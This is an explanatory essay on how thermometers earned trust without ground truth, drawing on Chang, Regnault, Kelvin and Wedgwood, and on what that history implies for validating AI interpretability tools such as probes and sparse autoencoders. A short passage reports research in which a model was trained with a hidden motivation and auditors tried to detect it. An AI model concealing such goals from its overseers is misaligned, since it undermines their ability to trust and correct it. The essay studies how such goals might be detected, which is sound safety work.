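# How measurement instruments earned trust without ground truth, and what this means for AI interpretability

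## How to check an instrument when the true answer is unknown

People normally check a measuring instrument against something they already trust. A shopkeeper tests a scale with a known weight, and a hospital tests a new blood analyser on samples whose contents another laboratory has certified. The correct answer, known independently of the instrument, is called the ground truth. The first instruments of a given kind have no ground truth to be checked against. The makers of early thermometers had no better thermometer to consult, and the first people to use a microscope could not confirm with the naked eye that the small things they saw were really there. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), is in the same position, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with its tools' readings.

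Thermometers show the difficulty in its simplest form. Take one glass tube of mercury and one of alcohol. Put both in melting ice and mark the level 0, put both in boiling water and mark the level 100, then divide the space between the marks into a hundred equal steps. The two thermometers now agree at 0 and at 100, because their maker forced them to. In between they disagree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the 2004 book of that name by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, gives readings for three liquids in the same conditions:

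| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of the three liquids can give correct readings in the middle of the scale, and all three may be wrong. Mercury looks reliable only because the table uses round mercury readings as its reference. If the table used round alcohol readings instead, mercury would appear to read high. Another, trusted thermometer would settle the matter, but any candidate would contain a liquid or gas whose expansion nobody had yet verified.

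### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang turned this puzzle into a general argument, which he called the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws"). It has four steps:

1. An investigator wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the investigator infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
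3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. Nobody can discover or test f by experiment, because that would take the values of both Y and X, and X is the unknown.

Dividing the tube into equal steps amounts to a guess at f. If V is the volume of the liquid, and V₀ and V₁₀₀ are its volumes at the two marks, the thermometer reads 100 × (V − V₀)/(V₁₀₀ − V₀). That number is the temperature only if the liquid expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. Comparing mercury with alcohol cannot test this assumption. If a set of true temperatures T and an expansion law for each liquid account for all the readings, then so do the temperatures h(T) with the two laws adjusted to match, where h is any strictly increasing function that leaves 0 and 100 unchanged. The pair of readings "50 and 44" therefore shows how mercury relates to alcohol, but not how either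 relates to temperature. Statisticians would call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

The same circle arises for quantities other than heat, and *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives the example of mass. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, and judging whether a method is reliable requires some theory of how mass relates to force and motion.

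One response is to deny that there is a true answer independent of how we measure. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that a ruler and a timed electromagnetic pulse would, strictly, measure two different quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard. As Tal notes, Bridgman's position makes every instrument automatically reliable. It therefore leaves no room to make an instrument more accurate. Mach's position does not easily explain why scientists often choose a standard on experimental grounds, as Victor Regnault did when he gave up mercury thermometers for air thermometers in the 1840s.

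How to check an instrument depends partly on what one thinks can justify a belief. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* defines foundationalism as the view that some beliefs justify themselves and all others need support from those. Coherentism holds that no belief justifies itself, and that beliefs earn acceptance by belonging to a system whose parts support one another. A foundationalist needs one certified thermometer or one certified law before thermometry can begin, and step four rules out both. Chang, a coherentist, thinks investigators can start from an imperfect standard and use its own results to correct it, a process he calls epistemic iteration. Whether the resulting coherence is evidence of truth is a harder question. The process can also fail, just as Newton's method for solving equations may never converge from a bad first guess, a comparison made in the notes.

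### What interpretability methods claim to read

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers fixed during training, and passes the results from layer to layer until the last layer predicts the next word. The list of numbers at an internal layer for a particular input is called an activation, and it is often thousands of numbers long. Anyone with access to the network can copy every number exactly, but the numbers have no labels showing what they mean. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that they are hard to interpret because each concept involves many neurons (single positions in the list) and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

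Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or task that they think the network represents. They often treat a feature as a direction. The activation a is a list of N numbers, and the direction w is another list of N numbers. The strength of the feature is their dot product, w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. To test whether a network represents the truth of a sentence, a researcher collects true and false sentences, records the activation a at one layer for each, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the researcher claims that the network represents truth at that layer. But the labels are ground truth about the sentences, not about the network, which may carry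 the information without using it, or may carry something else that correlates with truth in that collection.

Probes start from a concept and look for it in the network. With other methods, researchers take the network apart first and then investigate what the pieces do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction. The best-known tool of the second kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE as taking in an activation of size N and reconstructing it through a middle layer of size M, larger than N. The result is a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M, with nearly all the z's at zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. A person or another language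 model then looks at the inputs that make a latent active and writes a label for it. Anthropic extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet in this way, including one that became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on a picture of it. Training pushes an SAE towards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but it does not test whether a latent corresponds to a unit the network itself uses.

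Researchers can intervene on a model by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes a direction, and steering amplifies it. The model normally says it has no physical form, but when Anthropic amplified the bridge latent and asked, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic took such results to show that features shape behaviour and do not merely accompany certain words in the input. That seems right, but an effect on behaviour does not by itself prove that a feature's label is correct. Lee and colleagues point out that intervening on one feature often alters several behaviours, that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that distinct features can appear to drive the same behaviour with no principled way to choose between them.

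Chang's four steps apply unchanged if X is what the network represents and Y is the activation. The law f is then the interpretation, such as a probe's weights or the label on a latent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges the same problem for a newer tool that turns activations into English sentences. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a sentence describes it correctly. Instead, a second model rebuilds the activation from the sentence alone, and the explanation counts as good if the result closely matches the original. Some of the sentences still mention details absent from the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch those errors by looking at the text, but a sentence that was equally wrong about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch.

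Lee and colleagues construct a small case in which two interpretations of a neuron fit the same recorded activations. A model translates an English sentence about a doctor into Spanish and picks the masculine article *el*, and one neuron drives the choice. In the training texts, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may respond to "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to "male", in which case it does not. In a case this small, a researcher can test the two interpretations by writing new sentences in which only one of the properties is present. But for a network trained on a large part of the internet, nobody has a list of the properties that would need to be separated this way. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that explanations have no ground truth in real-world data, and that simulated data can supply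 only something that resembles it.

### Six checks that need no answer key

Makers and users of older instruments had a few ways to check them without knowing the true value in the case at hand. Each has at least a rough counterpart for neural networks.

| Check | Definition | Possible counterpart in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | A reproducible state, such as melting ice, to which a scale assigns a set value | No agreed one; perhaps inputs whose content nobody disputes |
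| Comparability | Instruments of one type agree with each other in the same situation | Two SAEs with different random starting values find the same latents in the same activations |
| Robustness | Methods whose sources of error are independent agree | A probe and an ablation experiment support the same claim |
| Intervention | Changing an internal part of the system has the effect that the reading implies | Removing a "refusal" direction stops the model from refusing |
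| Null test | The whole procedure, run on something known to lack the target, reports nothing | The method finds no concepts in a network with random weights |
| Planted answer | The method finds a signal or behaviour that someone put into the system on purpose | An auditor finds a goal that researchers trained into a model |

Even the simplest of these takes work, because someone has to show that a fixed point always occurs at the same temperature before there is a thermometer to measure it. The temperature of boiling water varied enough that Henry Cavendish, quoted by NYU, advised exposing the thermometer only to the steam.

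Comparability requires very little theory. It rests on what Chang calls the principle of single value: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, so two thermometers of the same type that differ cannot both be right. The requirement may still not single out one type of thermometer. According to the NYU notes, several types might each be self-consistent but differ from one another, or no type might pass. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) applies the requirement to machine learning and concludes that inspecting a single trained model cannot establish that it measures something stable. It recommends training several models and comparing them.

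Instruments of the same type can agree and still share a fault, so a robustness check needs an instrument that works on a different principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an experimenter who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test looks circular because the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. The experimenter can avoid this circularity by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on the law of thermal expansion.

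Null tests catch a different fault, where an instrument returns a plausible number whatever it is applied to. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a case from the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The instrument scored how far a given direction lay inside a three-dimensional "moral subspace" of the activations, at the position just before the model's answer. A low score for the direction that tracks refusal would have suggested that refusal has little to do with the model's representation of morality. But directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47 there, while random directions with the same statistics as the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. Activations at that position vary in only about fifteen effective dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace captures a good part of almost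 any direction; the expected score is roughly √(3/14.7), or 0.45. A low score at that position was therefore not evidence that a direction was unrelated to morality, which one could not tell from the score alone.

### Trust, warranted trust and trust for a purpose

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI model as a person's belief that the model will keep to some contract, where the person stands to lose if it does not. Trust is the person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, so either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The definition applies to instruments with little change. A researcher who believes the label on a latent because the label reads well has unwarranted trust, even if the label happens to be right.

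Jacovi and colleagues also insist that the contract be explicit and include the context of use. A mercury thermometer that works well for a fever may mislead in a furnace. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Any claim that an SAE or probe is trustworthy should therefore specify the context in which it will be used.

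Whether a result is good enough depends on what the instrument is used for. Anthropic trained a hidden motivation into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool that turns activations into sentences, even without access to the training data that implanted the motivation, and less than 3 per cent of the time without the tool. That is a large gain for an investigator who wants leads, but it is worth very little for certifying that a model has no hidden motivation, because the auditor missed the planted one in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

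Ground truth is also available for some purposes. A company that uses a probe to flag requests for malware can compare the flags with the labels of people who have read the requests. It does not need to know whether the probe's direction is the network's own concept of malware. Someone who wants to know whether a model in use is concealing a plan has no such labeled cases and has to rely on the indirect checks.

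## The thermometer

Thermometry is a well-documented case of people building a trusted instrument from indirect checks alone, which took more than two centuries. In the 1590s Galileo revived an ancient device, the thermoscope, in which warming air pushed a column of water down a glass tube with no scale. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) dates the first versions with a scale to the early 1600s. A thermoscope can show that two things are equally hot or that one is hotter, but not by how much.

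At first people could judge a thermoscope only by their sense of touch. They accepted it because the column mostly moved one way when they felt warmer and the other way when they felt colder. Then they used it to correct their sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermoscope moved around the bowl stays at one level. According to the NYU notes, Chang calls this attitude the principle of respect: a new standard has to agree reasonably well with the old one but may overrule it in particular cases. The same thing happened several more times with better instruments.

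### Making fixed points

To put numbers on the tube, makers needed fixed points. NYU lists some that they tried between 1600 and 1771, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. A thermoscope is enough to rule out the bad ones. Anyone can put it in melting ice on different days and check whether the column returns to the same mark on the glass, without knowing how much hotter one mark is than another.

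Boiling water did badly on this test. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven, including Henry Cavendish and the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, to decide how makers should mark their thermometers. Heberden, Planta and colleagues (1777) found in *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* that even the best makers placed the boiling mark two or three degrees Fahrenheit higher on some thermometers than on others.

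The committee traced most of the difference to two causes. Makers had never agreed on an air pressure for marking the boiling point, and water boils about 1.6°F hotter when the barometer rises from 29.5 to 30.5 inches. They also differed in how much of the tube they heated. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume per degree Fahrenheit, so if a length of tube covering 180 degrees of the scale stays 100 degrees cooler than the bulb, the thermometer reads 180 × 100/11,500, or about 1.6 degrees, too low. To correct for both, the committee set a standard pressure of 29.8 inches and designed a covered pot in which steam surrounded nearly all the mercury.

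The committee then compared a bulb dipped in the water with a bulb held in the steam above. In the water, the reading rose by about 0.06 degrees for each extra inch of depth, and on a single day it could vary by half a degree depending on how the committee ran the trial. In the steam, almost nothing they did changed the reading by more than a tenth of a degree. The committee therefore recommended steam, but still allowed two methods that used the water. Even after correction for pressure, readings in steam on different days usually differed by up to a quarter of a degree, and in one case by 0.65. "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to," they wrote. The University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry* notes that in some trials the committee also found gently boiling water hotter than vigorously boiling water, the opposite of what De Luc had observed.

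De Luc already had reason to doubt that water has one boiling temperature. He wanted to know how hot water must be to turn into vapour where it touches the source of heat. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* describes how he let drops of water fall into hot oil and estimated that they burst into vapour at about 112°C. To confirm this with more water, he had to remove the dissolved air, because water evaporates into air bubbles and seems to boil early. Putting a thermometer into the purified water let air back in, so he sealed the thermometer in first, then shook the flask almost constantly for four weeks to drive the air out. At normal pressure, the airless water reached 112.2°C and then exploded into vapour.

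Others found the same effect in less extreme conditions. According to NYU, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured water boiling at 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one in 1812, and he brought the water in the glass vessel down to 100.000°C by adding iron filings. In 1869 Georg Krebs heated liquid water to 200°C. Water in a kitchen boils steadily near 100°C because it contains plenty of air and ordinary vessels are slightly dirty or rough.

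Cavendish had a theory of why steam gave a more fixed temperature than boiling water. He thought that a bubble rising through overheated water makes the water around it evaporate, which cools that water, so the bubble leaves the surface at the normal boiling temperature. He believed that steam turns back into water at once if it cools any further. De Luc objected that steam and water mix so thoroughly that each must affect the other's temperature, and that he had seen steam cool without condensing. The University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* explains that Cavendish needed to estimate how fast evaporation cools the bubble to defend his theory properly, but had no means of doing so. De Luc suggested setting the causes aside and going straight to tests. The committee members thus agreed on a procedure without agreeing on why it worked. In 1842 François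 Marcet provided better evidence than the committee had, finding that water boiling at over 105°C gave off steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

De Luc was right that steam can cool without condensing. Around 1880 John Aitken let steam into a vessel of air that he had filtered through cotton wool, and no fog formed. Steam needs specks of dust to condense on, and without them it can cool well below the temperature at which it normally condenses. The steam point had stayed steady because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had filtered it. The committee's procedure was therefore good enough to found a scale on, but its users did not know which changes in conditions, such as cleaner air in the laboratory, could make the fixed point less reliable.

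### De Luc's mixtures

Two fixed points leave the middle of the scale open, and there mercury, alcohol and water disagree. De Luc tried to produce a known temperature in the middle. If someone mixes a mass m₁ of water at temperature t₁ with a mass m₂ at t₂, and no heat escapes, the mixture should reach t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂)/(m₁ + m₂). Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should end up exactly halfway. De Luc used a scale with boiling water at 80, so halfway was 40. The NYU notes give what thermometers with different liquids read when the calculated temperature was 40.0:

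| Liquid | Reading |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Spirit (alcohol) | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

Mercury came closest, and De Luc was delighted: nature, he wrote, had given us this mineral for making thermometers.

But the calculation assumes that water has a constant specific heat, meaning that warming it by one degree takes as much heat near freezing as near boiling. If hot water needs more heat per degree, it also gives up more as it cools, and the mixture ends above 40 rather than below it, as it would if hot water needed less. If the specific heat fell steadily by just 13 per cent between freezing and boiling, the mixture would settle at 38.6, and mercury would be exactly right. With a larger fall, one of the oils would be the most accurate. Nobody could measure how the specific heat of water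 changes with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted.

Theories of heat could not settle the matter because they disagreed about the direction of the error. Most scientists around 1800 thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. John Dalton argued in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, which reduces their capacity to hold caloric, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who followed a different caloric theory, concluded in 1803 that it must be cooler. Dalton saw little use in mixing water to find the true midpoint until someone had established how specific heat behaves.

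Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue for air instead. He assumed that a gas has pressure P = K₁ρ²c² and temperature T = K₂ρc², where ρ is its density and c is the free caloric in each molecule. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume rises in proportion to the temperature, and an air thermometer measures temperature correctly. The algebra is right, but it depends on assumptions about caloric, a fluid that does not exist.

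### Regnault's comparability test

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his main results in 1847, tried to avoid relying on any theory of heat. He tested whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when their maker changed something that should not matter. The test relies on the principle of single value, which implies that if two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354 and 360, at least one of them is wrong. Chang holds that neither logic nor experiment can justify this principle. He argues that we would not accept anything that violated it as part of reality, but concedes that such principles might turn out to be false.

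Regnault's test improved on De Luc's because it needed fewer assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses, never just one. De Luc's experiment tested the even expansion of mercury together with the conservation of heat and the constancy of water's specific heat, so if the result had been wrong, he could not have known which of the three to give up. Regnault assumed almost nothing beyond the principle of single value. Chang calls this approach minimalist overdetermination, which means determining the same quantity more than once, with as few assumptions as possible, and checking whether the answers match.

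Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from four kinds of glass with an air thermometer. The table, worked out from the readings in the NYU notes, shows how many degrees centigrade each mercury thermometer stood above or below the air thermometer:

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
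| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, the mercury thermometer in crystal read 360.50 and the one in ordinary glass read 354.00, a difference of 6.5 degrees. The bulb expands along with the mercury, and different glasses expand differently, so mercury thermometers do not all share a single scale.

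Regnault's air thermometers kept the volume of the air nearly constant and measured its pressure. He varied the design by filling one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point and another with air at 583 millimetres, which was about a quarter less dense. The two thermometers gave the same reading at 95.57°C, but differed by 0.17 degrees at 156°C, 0.04 at 239°C and 0.29 at 340°C, the largest gap in the series. Researchers run much the same comparison when they train several sparse autoencoders on one network from different random seeds.

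Makers could have made mercury thermometers agree by prescribing one kind of glass, just as they had prescribed one air pressure for the boiling point. The test does not rule this out, and it has no definite end, because someone can always think of another thing to vary. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) concludes that Regnault eventually had to use trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough to build on. Air thermometers needed fewer such rules, which I think is a practical reason to prefer them but not a reason to think they are correct.

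Regnault's own data show the limit of comparability. He compared his air thermometer with one containing a different gas, which NYU lists as sulfuric acid. The two agreed at 98°C but differed by 0.46 degrees at 137°C, 1.21 at 195°C and 2.95 at 321°C. Machin writes that Regnault found that air and other gases, such as hydrogen, indicated the same temperatures, but this clearly did not hold for every gas. Regnault could not use comparability to tell which gas expanded evenly, or whether any did, because two air thermometers of different density may well share any peculiarity of air.

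The apparatus also contained mercury thermometers, which Regnault had found inadequate. Some of the air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, at a different temperature from the rest, and he used the mercury thermometers to measure that temperature and correct for it. NYU gives Chang's reasons why this was acceptable. The tubes held little air, so an error in its temperature hardly changed the result. They were also fairly cool, and mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100°C and not much worse just above. Finally, Regnault judged the air thermometers by whether their final readings agreed, rather than by proving each step sound. A bad correction would probably have made the readings disagree, at least if it affected the two instruments differently.

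### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with Regnault in Paris in 1845. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the practical side of thermometry as complete as anyone could desire, but he was dissatisfied with the theory. Scientists still defined temperature by how one chosen substance behaved when heated, and he wanted a definition that did not depend on any particular substance.

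He found it in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work, and gives out the rest at a lower temperature. Carnot had shown that if an engine is reversible, with no friction and no heat lost across a temperature gap, its efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether steam, air or anything else pushes the piston. In 1848 Thomson proposed a scale on which one unit of heat would produce the same amount of work for each degree it dropped, at any temperature. According to the NYU notes, 200°C on the air thermometer was about 180 on this scale.

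Thomson soon had to revise this. Carnot had assumed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, as a waterwheel does with water, whereas James Joule had shown that an engine uses up heat in doing work. In 1854 the two of them published a new definition in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion.--Part II*. If a reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at T₂, then

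T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

This fixes only the ratios between temperatures, so the size of a degree still has to be chosen. Joule and Thomson kept 100 degrees between melting ice and steam, then estimated by experiment that ice melts at about 273.7 degrees. By that estimate, an engine running between the two points would take in 373.7 units of heat for every 273.7 it gave out, and turn the remaining 100 into work.

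The definition frees temperature from any particular substance, but it still involves a choice. Carnot's function, written μ, gives the work that an engine can get from each unit of heat when the two temperatures are very close together. In their 1854 paper, Joule and Thomson noted that temperature could be defined as μ or as "any arbitrary function" of it. They chose T = J/μ, where J converts units of heat into units of work. The evidence had not ruled out the other scales, but this one gave simple laws and, as their experiments showed, would almost match the air-thermometer scale already in use.

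### Correcting a thermometer with its own readings

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so Thomson needed something real that would show his temperature, and an ideal gas would do. Such a gas obeys pv = ct, where p is pressure, v is volume, c is a constant and t is the gas thermometer's temperature, measured from the point where the pressure would be zero. When the gas expands slowly from v₀ to v₁ at a constant temperature, it does work W = ct·log(v₁/v₀), and W changes with t at the rate W/t. In Carnot's theory the corresponding rate is JQ/T, where Q is the heat absorbed. The two rates match, with t in place of T, if W = JQ, which means that all the heat the gas absorbs turns into work, as Julius Robert Mayer hypothesized.

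Joule and Thomson tested how closely real gases match an ideal gas by forcing them through a porous plug from high pressure to low. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in, while a real one should cool a little. *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion.--Part IV* (1862) puts the cooling of air at 0.0176 degrees for each pound per square inch of pressure difference. Joule and Thomson could use such measurements to calculate how far a real air thermometer deviates from the absolute scale. For Regnault's standard air thermometer, the 1854 paper gives a gap of less than a twentieth of a degree between 0 and 100°C, and about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

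They measured the cooling in the plug experiment with ordinary thermometers, which ultimately rely on the scale they were trying to correct. This looks circular, but the correction is small, so a small error in it hardly matters. If the thermometers were wrong by one per cent, a correction of 0.4 degrees would be wrong by roughly 0.004 degrees.

Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier turned this reply into a procedure in 1887. They wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where R is a constant and φ measures how far the gas departs from an ideal one. The plug experiments gave φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³, where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the temperature of melting ice. This formula contains T, the unknown, so one starts with a guess for T and improves it. Suppose an air thermometer works at standard pressure, its maker has marked it at 0 and 100, and ice melts at 273.15 on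 the absolute scale.

1. The thermometer reads 299.80. Take this as the first guess, so that T = 572.95.
2. Put the guess into the formula for φ. The result is about 0.000127.
3. Put that φ into the gas law, along with the values of φ at the two fixed points (0.001173 and 0.000460), and solve for T. The corrected reading is 300.00.
4. Calculate φ again from the corrected temperature and solve once more. The reading changes by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

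Chang uses this as an example of epistemic iteration. Scientists used the air thermometer before anyone had proved it right, and its own readings helped them work out how wrong it was. Thermometry as a whole developed in the same way, from touch to thermoscopes, then to numbered thermometers, to Regnault's air thermometer, and finally to an air thermometer with corrections. Realists and coherentists disagree about whether the readings were approaching a value that existed all along. Chang thinks the real values came into being only when the procedure succeeded.

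Convergence alone doesn't show that the answer is right, because a wrong formula for φ would have converged just as quickly on a wrong answer. The steps above remove only the error that comes from starting with the wrong temperature. NYU therefore also requires showing that the corrections shrink for each gas and that all the gas thermometers end up in agreement. The second is the harder test, because different gases need different corrections.

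Joule and Thomson's estimate of 273.7 for the temperature of melting ice shows how far off such work could still be. They calculated Carnot's function from eight experiments at 16°C. One method of calculation put melting ice at 273.68, and another, based on the engineer William Rankine's formula for the pressure of air, put it nearly a degree lower. They settled on 273.7 and thought it uncertain by two or three tenths of a degree. The modern figure is 273.15, so their error was about twice their estimated uncertainty.

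Gas thermometers also proved too slow and awkward for everyday use. One at the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, which measures the speed of sound in argon, can take a week to measure one temperature. Callendar promoted a thermometer based on the electrical resistance of platinum, which people could calibrate against a gas thermometer and then use anywhere. According to Machin, an international agreement in 1927 set temperatures for several fixed points, such as the boiling point of sulphur, and made the platinum thermometer the standard for much of the range between them. Revisions followed in 1948, 1968 and 1990. At moderate and low temperatures, the current scale differs from the absolute scale by at most about 0.01 degrees.

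The kelvin was defined using water until May 2019. The definition adopted in 1954 set the triple point of water, where ice, liquid water and vapour exist together, at exactly 273.16 K. The current definition instead fixes the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, at 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and does not refer to any substance. The temperature of the triple point, which was exact by definition for 65 years, now has to be measured.

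### Measuring beyond the tested range

Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 350°C, and a mercury thermometer works only between the temperatures at which mercury freezes and boils. Outside those limits, an instrument may still give readings that no longer measure temperature. Johann Gmelin, working in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120°F (−84°C) on a thermometer whose mercury had frozen, and he praised the instrument for being free of the deceptions of the senses.

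Chang sets two conditions for extending a scale, which the NYU notes call conformity and overlap. Conformity means that the new standard should fit whatever the concept already means in the new range. For example, people knew that a furnace that melts iron is hotter than one that melts only lead before anyone could measure either temperature. Overlap means that the old and new standards should give consistent results wherever both work.

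The freezing point of mercury illustrates both conditions. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins, at Fort Albany in Canada, placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together. The outer mercury froze while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid, and the thermometer read −40°F (−40°C). The result depended on mercury shrinking evenly down to its freezing point, which no one had shown. In 1837 Claude Pouillet returned to the question with an air thermometer and a thermocouple, a junction of bismuth and copper that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. Down to the temperature of a paste made with dry ice, the current changed in proportion to the air thermometer's reading. He then used the thermocouple to measure mercury's freezing point as −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. Air, an electric current and alcohol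 have little in common, so thermometers based on them are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood had only one instrument for measuring very high temperatures. He made it because words such as "bright red" were too vague to describe the heat of his kilns. *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782) describes how he used the fact that clay shrinks permanently when fired. He made clay pieces half an inch wide, put one in the fire, let it cool, and slid it along a brass channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches over 240 divisions. The division at which it stuck gave the temperature. He claimed that the shrinkage depended only on how hot the fire was, not on how long the piece stayed in it. He also offered the Royal Society part of a Cornish clay bed that would supply the world with thermometer pieces for ages.

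His scale started at red heat, well above the boiling point of mercury, so it did not overlap with Fahrenheit's at all. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), bridged the gap with a piece of silver, which expands measurably in both ranges. Between 50°F and boiling water, the silver moved 8 divisions in its own gauge, or about 20°F per division. Between 50°F and boiling mercury it moved 27.5 divisions, which again made 20°F each. He then heated the silver and the clay together in a large oven and found two matching points. When the clay read 2¼, the silver gave 1,370°F, and when the clay read 6¼, the silver gave 1,890°F. A rise of 4 degrees in clay therefore equalled 520°F, which makes 130°F for each clay degree, and

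°F = 1,077.5 + 130 × (clay degrees).

Gold melted at 32 clay degrees, so its melting point came out at 5,237°F. The modern value is about 1,948°F.

Wedgwood had drawn a line through two points only 4 clay degrees apart and extended it to 160, the greatest heat he had reached. His scale was fairly accurate at the bottom, where he put the red heat visible in daylight at 1,077°F, compared with the modern figure of 1,036°F. But for the scale to give the correct melting point of gold, the average clay degree between red heat and 32 would have to be less than 30°F, not 130°F. Either silver does not expand evenly above the boiling point of mercury, or clay does not shrink evenly, or the two pieces in the oven were not equally hot. His experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

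Josiah Wedgwood tried to check his results against an independent method, Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace's technique of measuring heat by how much ice a hot body melts. He chose it because it relied on a different principle, but the check failed. The same clay piece, heated in boiling water each time, produced 22 grains of water, then 12 grains, then less than three drops. Some of the meltwater had frozen again around the piece, and the pounded ice had absorbed water. Wedgwood reported the failure, and his scale continued to depend on a piece of silver.

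### Why Wedgwood's scale lost

Critics of Wedgwood's clay scale complained that others could not reproduce his clay pieces, that his conversion into Fahrenheit gave figures much too high, and that he had no reason to think clay shrinks evenly. These complaints were fair, but similar ones applied to the critics' own methods. Some measured how long a hot object took to cool, using a law of cooling that no one had tested at such temperatures. Others melted ice or warmed water with a hot piece of metal, and assumed that the metal's specific heat stayed constant, much as De Luc had assumed about water. Those who measured the expansion of a platinum rod assumed that it expanded evenly. Air thermometers had no strong experimental support until Regnault's work in the 1840s, and even he did not test them in a furnace. Chang concludes that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's,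 and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

The figures that NYU reproduces from his book allow us to see how good that agreement was. All are melting points in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Metal | Clay scale (130°F per degree) | Estimates by rival methods | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,000 to 2,233 | about 1,763 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 1,301 to 2,590 | about 1,948 |
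| Copper | 4,587 | 1,450 to 2,548 | about 1,984 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 1,601 to 3,479 | 2,100 to 2,190 |
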